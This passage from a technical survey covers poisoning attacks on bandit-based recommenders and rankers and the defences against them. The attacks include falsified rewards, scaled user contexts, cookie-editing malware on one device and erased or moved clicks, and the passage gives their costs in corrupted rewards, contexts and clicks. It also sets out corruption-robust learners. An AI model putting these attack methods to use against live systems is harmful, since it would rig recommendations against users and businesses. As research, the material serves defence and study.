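The last constraint keeps false rewards on the same scale as real ones. Wang and colleagues prove that the target is attackable exactly when the largest $\epsilon$ is positive. In that case, an attacker who knows $\theta^*$ can generate the competitors' rewards from the false weights, and any learner with sublinear regret will settle on the target after a total change to the rewards of only $o(T)$. Otherwise, LinUCB resists every attack that changes the rewards by a total of $o(T)$.

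Separate arms are the special case in which each arm has its own feature. The attacker can then lower one competitor's weight without affecting any other arm, so every target is attackable, and this obstacle did not arise in the earlier attacks.

"Unattackable" means only that some good learner resists the attack. Plain UCB, which ignores the features, would still be just as easy to steer towards restaurant 3. The term also covers only attacks that promote restaurant 3. An attacker who just wants to hurt restaurant 1 can promote restaurant 2, and users would then lose 0.5 per round.

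### Attacking without knowing the weights

An attacker who doesn't know $\theta^*$ can't tell in advance whether the target is attackable. Wang and colleagues' *two-stage attack* tests this first. For $T_1$ rounds, it replaces every reward with one generated from weights that make the target look best. The learner therefore mostly pulls the target, and the attacker uses the genuine rewards it intercepts to estimate the target's mean. It then solves the problem above and gives up if no positive $\epsilon$ exists. Otherwise, it falsifies only the competitors' rewards from then on, except for one large correction to the target's reward that cancels the false rewards from the first stage.

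Against LinUCB, the best choice is $T_1=\sqrt T$, which makes the summed changes of order $T^{3/4}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Over a million rounds, that is about 32,000, ignoring constant factors, whereas the total for separate arms is logarithmic. Against Robust Phased Elimination, a learner designed to tolerate corruption, the total is of order $T^{4/5}$, or about 63,000 over the same number of rounds.

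The correction can exceed any fixed limit on rewards. If the first stage recorded 1,000 ratings averaging 0.75 for a target with a true mean of 0.25, the correction is about −500. The attacker could instead record the target's next 2,000 ratings as zero, which has the same effect on its average and is still sublinear. Wang and colleagues don't analyse this alternative, but they acknowledge that a learner could detect the change in rewards between the two stages.

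In simulations with 30 arms, ten features and 10,000 rounds, the attack steered both learners toward the target. The results don't show how common unattackable targets are, because the researchers redrew each problem until the target was attackable. They also scaled all feature vectors to length 1, which makes any target with a positive mean attackable because false weights pointing in the target's direction give every other arm a lower predicted reward.

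### Changing the description of the user

*Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* (Garcelon, Tarbouriech and colleagues, 2020) studies a different linear model. In each round the learner sees a vector $x_t$ describing the current user, called the *context*, and each arm has its own weights. A false reward for one arm therefore does not change the estimates for the others. The paper's first attack replaces the reward of every non-target arm with noise around zero, or with the lowest reward, and works against any learner with sublinear regret.

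Their second attack leaves the rewards alone and alters the context before the learner chooses. It requires a positive lower bound $\nu$ on the target's expected reward. Whenever LinUCB is about to choose a competitor, the attacker multiplies the whole context by $2/\nu$. If $\nu$ is 0.4, every feature is multiplied by five, so a user who eats out twice a week appears to eat out ten times a week. LinUCB still chooses the same competitor, because the scaling multiplies every arm's index by five. But it then fits an ordinary rating, say 0.8, to features five times their true size, so it learns weights that are a fifth of the true ones. For the same user with unaltered features, it predicts a rating of 0.16, well below the target's expected reward of at least 0.4.

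The proof covers LinUCB when genuine contexts are short enough for the scaled ones to stay within the permitted length. In that case the summed changes to the contexts grow at most like a power of $\log T$. Garcelon and colleagues also tried the attack on other learners, with 30 percent of the arms as targets. The table gives the share of a million rounds in which each learner chose one of them, without and with the attack:

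| Learner | Simulated data | Jester (jokes) | MovieLens (films) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinUCB | 29% → 99% | 27% → 98% | 31% → 99.6% |
| ε-greedy | 26% → 90% | 26% → 99.9% | 32% → 99.9% |
| Linear Thompson sampling | 27% → 31% | 26% → 97% | 33% → 99% |

The failure against Thompson sampling on simulated data may come from its randomness, since the attacker can't be sure which arm it will choose.

A third attack requires access to only one user's device, for example through malware that edits cookies. Each time this user visits, the attacker makes the smallest change to the context that makes LinUCB choose the target. This works only if LinUCB would choose the target for some context. When the attacker solved the full optimisation problem, LinUCB chose the target on 88 percent of the user's visits with simulated data and on more than 99.9 percent with the two real datasets. The total change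 to the contexts grows with every visit, and the attacker has to read the learner's internal estimates. *Learning to Attack* (2026) also limits the attacker's budget and uses a bandit algorithm to poison contexts, with tests on Yelp and MovieLens data.

### Limiting what one false reward can do

A learner can use the features to defend itself too. In the Robust Phased Elimination of Bogunovic and colleagues, each epoch has three steps:

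1. The learner picks a small set of arms, and a number of pulls for each, that together give a good estimate of every remaining arm's reward. The size of this set depends on the number of features $d$ and hardly at all on the number of arms.
2. It averages each chosen arm's rewards and, like BARBAR, uses only this epoch's data to fit the weights.
3. It drops the arms whose predicted reward is too far below the leader's, with a margin that includes an allowance for the corruption budget $C$.

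If the learner knows $C$, corruption adds regret of order $d^{3/2}C\log T$, and no learner can get this below order $dC$. If the learner doesn't know $C$, it starts with a large allowance for corruption and reduces it each epoch, which adds the $C^2$ term mentioned earlier. In this case, it may drop the best arm, but only when one nearly as good remains.

This method has to pull the same arms repeatedly, which is impossible if the available arms change with every user. He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, change the regression instead. In ordinary regression, a false reward does the most damage when the arm's features are unfamiliar, because few other observations contradict it. The learner's uncertainty about an arm is $u(x)=\sqrt{x^\top\Sigma^{-1}x}$, where the matrix $\Sigma$ summarises the feature vectors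 it has already seen. He and colleagues give each observation the weight

$$w=\min\left\{1,\ \frac{\alpha}{u(x)}\right\}.$$

For separate arms, $u$ is about $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the total weight of the arm's ratings. With $\alpha=0.1$, the first rating gets a weight of about 0.1, and later ratings get full weight once the arm's total reaches about 100.

A reward falsified by $c$ now contributes an error of at most $\alpha|c|$, so all false rewards together contribute at most $\alpha C$. A learner that knows $C$ sets $\alpha$ to about $\sigma\sqrt d/C$, which makes this error no larger than the one from ordinary noise. The regret is of order $d\sqrt T+dC$, ignoring logarithms, even if the attacker sees the pull. Earlier methods of this kind had a corruption term of $dC\sqrt T$ instead of $dC$. With ten features, a million rounds and $C=100$, the corruption term falls from a million, which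 guarantees nothing over that many rounds, to 1,000.

If $C$ is unknown, the learner can guess a budget, as with separate arms. A guess of $\sqrt T$, here 1,000, keeps the regret at order $d\sqrt T$ as long as $C$ does not exceed the guess. He and colleagues prove that no learner with near-optimal regret on uncorrupted data can tolerate a budget of higher order than $\sqrt T$. Against an attacker who acts before the pull, combining their algorithm with an existing method for unknown budgets keeps the additive $dC$ term. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (Liu, 2024) fully characterises the gap between the two kinds of attacker.

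*Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption*, a more recent paper, extends these guarantees to rewards that are both corrupted and heavy-tailed. Its method uses a fixed amount of computation per round, while an earlier one had to refit all past data each time. With finite variance, its regret guarantee is again $d\sqrt T+dC$. If only the moment of order 1.5 is finite, the guarantee becomes $dT^{2/3}+dT^{1/6}C$, so over a million rounds each unit of corruption adds ten times as much regret to the guarantee as it does with finite variance.

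*Corruption-Robust Sparse Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsack Constraints* (2026) adds resource limits, such as an advertising budget, to the problem. In its main simulations, at the two highest corruption levels tested, corruption raised regret less for the robust methods than for a standard one. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) studies linear problems in which an opponent sets the underlying rewards as well as the corruption.

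### False clicks in a ranked list

A search engine or online shop shows several items at once and learns from clicks. In the *position-based* click model, a user looks at position $k$ with probability $\kappa_k$, which decreases down the page, and clicks item $i$ with probability $\mu_i$ if they look at it. If half of users look at a position, an item there with $\mu_i=0.4$ gets clicks from 20 percent of all users.

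With click feedback, every false signal must be a click or a non-click. *Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Click Feedback* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) starts with a single slot. The attack by Jun and colleagues keeps each competitor's average below a moving ceiling, which may require subtracting 0.4 or 3 from a click, and neither result is valid feedback. Always rounding up to a whole click makes the total manipulation large, while skipping the change may leave the competitor's average above the ceiling.

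Their solution is *conservative estimation*, in which the attacker stores the last ceiling that each competitor's average met. When a competitor gets a click, the attacker checks whether erasing it would be enough to meet the current ceiling. If the ceiling has fallen too far for that, the attacker uses the stored one. The stored ceiling is still safe because the target's true mean hasn't changed, and erasing one click is always enough to meet it.

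Zuo and colleagues prove that UCB then pulls each competitor at most $1+3\log T/\Delta_0^2$ times, where $\Delta_0$ is the attacker's extra margin, and that the attacker erases on the order of $\log T$ clicks. The theorem sets no upper limit on $\Delta_0$, but the floor argument implies one. A competitor with no recorded clicks still gets about $2.25\log T/\mu_K^2$ pulls, so the bound can't hold if $\Delta_0$ is much larger than the target's click rate $\mu_K$. If 1 percent of users click the target and the margin is 0.01, the bound allows about 414,000 pulls of each competitor in a million rounds.

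To promote a target item in a ranked list with $M$ positions, the attacker picks $M-1$ companions for it at random and erases clicks only on items outside this group. If the attacker erased clicks on every item except the target, the learner would still have to fill the other $M-1$ positions with attacked items, and the number of erased clicks would grow in proportion to $T$. With the companions, the number of erased clicks is still of order $\log T$ against PBM-UCB, a version of UCB for the position-based model, but the bound grows as $1/\kappa_M^2$, where $\kappa_M$ is the chance that users look at the last position.

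The experiments used 100,000 lists, with either 16 simulated items in eight positions or 100 MovieLens films in ten. The attack promoted the target about as well as erasing every click outside the group, but changed the clicks 50 percent less in the simulation and 40 percent less on MovieLens. This is surprising because, under ordinary UCB, erasing everything suppressed competitors with the least total change. If the target wasn't the worst item, erasing every click outside the group may have needlessly suppressed items that were already worse than the whole group.

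The *cascade* model assumes that users read from the top and stop at the first item they click. The attacker moves a click to the next item from its group, if there is one, because simply erasing the click would record the user as having rejected everything further down, including the target. The total manipulation is again logarithmic, but the bound on how often competitors appear is divided by the product of the $M-1$ highest click rates. With ten positions ($M=10$) and click rates of 10 percent, that product is one in a billion, which makes the bound too large to guarantee anything at a realistic horizon.

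Zuo and colleagues also attack rankers whose algorithm they don't know, by erasing each competitor's clicks with a probability just high enough to bring its click rate down to the group's. Another 2023 paper, *Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Stochastic Click Models*, likewise attacks any ranker with sublinear regret and has a separate method for the rankers BatchRank and TopRank.

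Defences followed two years later. Xie, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions*, give algorithms for the cascade model with known and unknown corruption budgets. Regret is logarithmic when clicks are uncorrupted, and corruption adds a term that grows linearly with its amount. Ghaffari and Sitaraman (2025), in *Online Learning to Rank under Corruption*, average medians instead of raw observations and also report that corruption causes only an additive increase in regret.

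### Would a realistic attacker have this access?

| Attack | Are the false values valid? | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage attack on a linear bandit | No | Every reward |
| Lowest reward for every competitor | Yes | Every competitor's reward |
| Scaled contexts | Only if genuine contexts are short | Every context, and LinUCB's next choice |
| One infected device | Rewards are genuine, but the context may fit no real user | One user's context, and the learner's estimates |
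| Erased or moved clicks | Yes | Every list and click |

The click attacks stay within the limit on values but require an intruder inside the system. An attack by an outsider with fake accounts more closely resembles fake data injection, which Zeng and colleagues define only for separate arms. Their work on warm starts is also limited to separate arms. No published analysis appears to cover injection into linear bandits or ranked lists.

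Some of the arguments above should also apply to fake records. Restaurant 3 would still be impossible to promote under LinUCB with $o(T)$ fake records, because its genuine ratings would still fix the weight on experience. The weights from He and colleagues would also limit the influence of fake records, as they do for altered ones, as long as $C$ is at least the summed distance between the fake ratings and the true means.

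Ranked lists may help an outside attacker. In the position-based model, a fake user who is shown ten items and clicks only the target adds a non-click to each of the nine competitors in a single visit.
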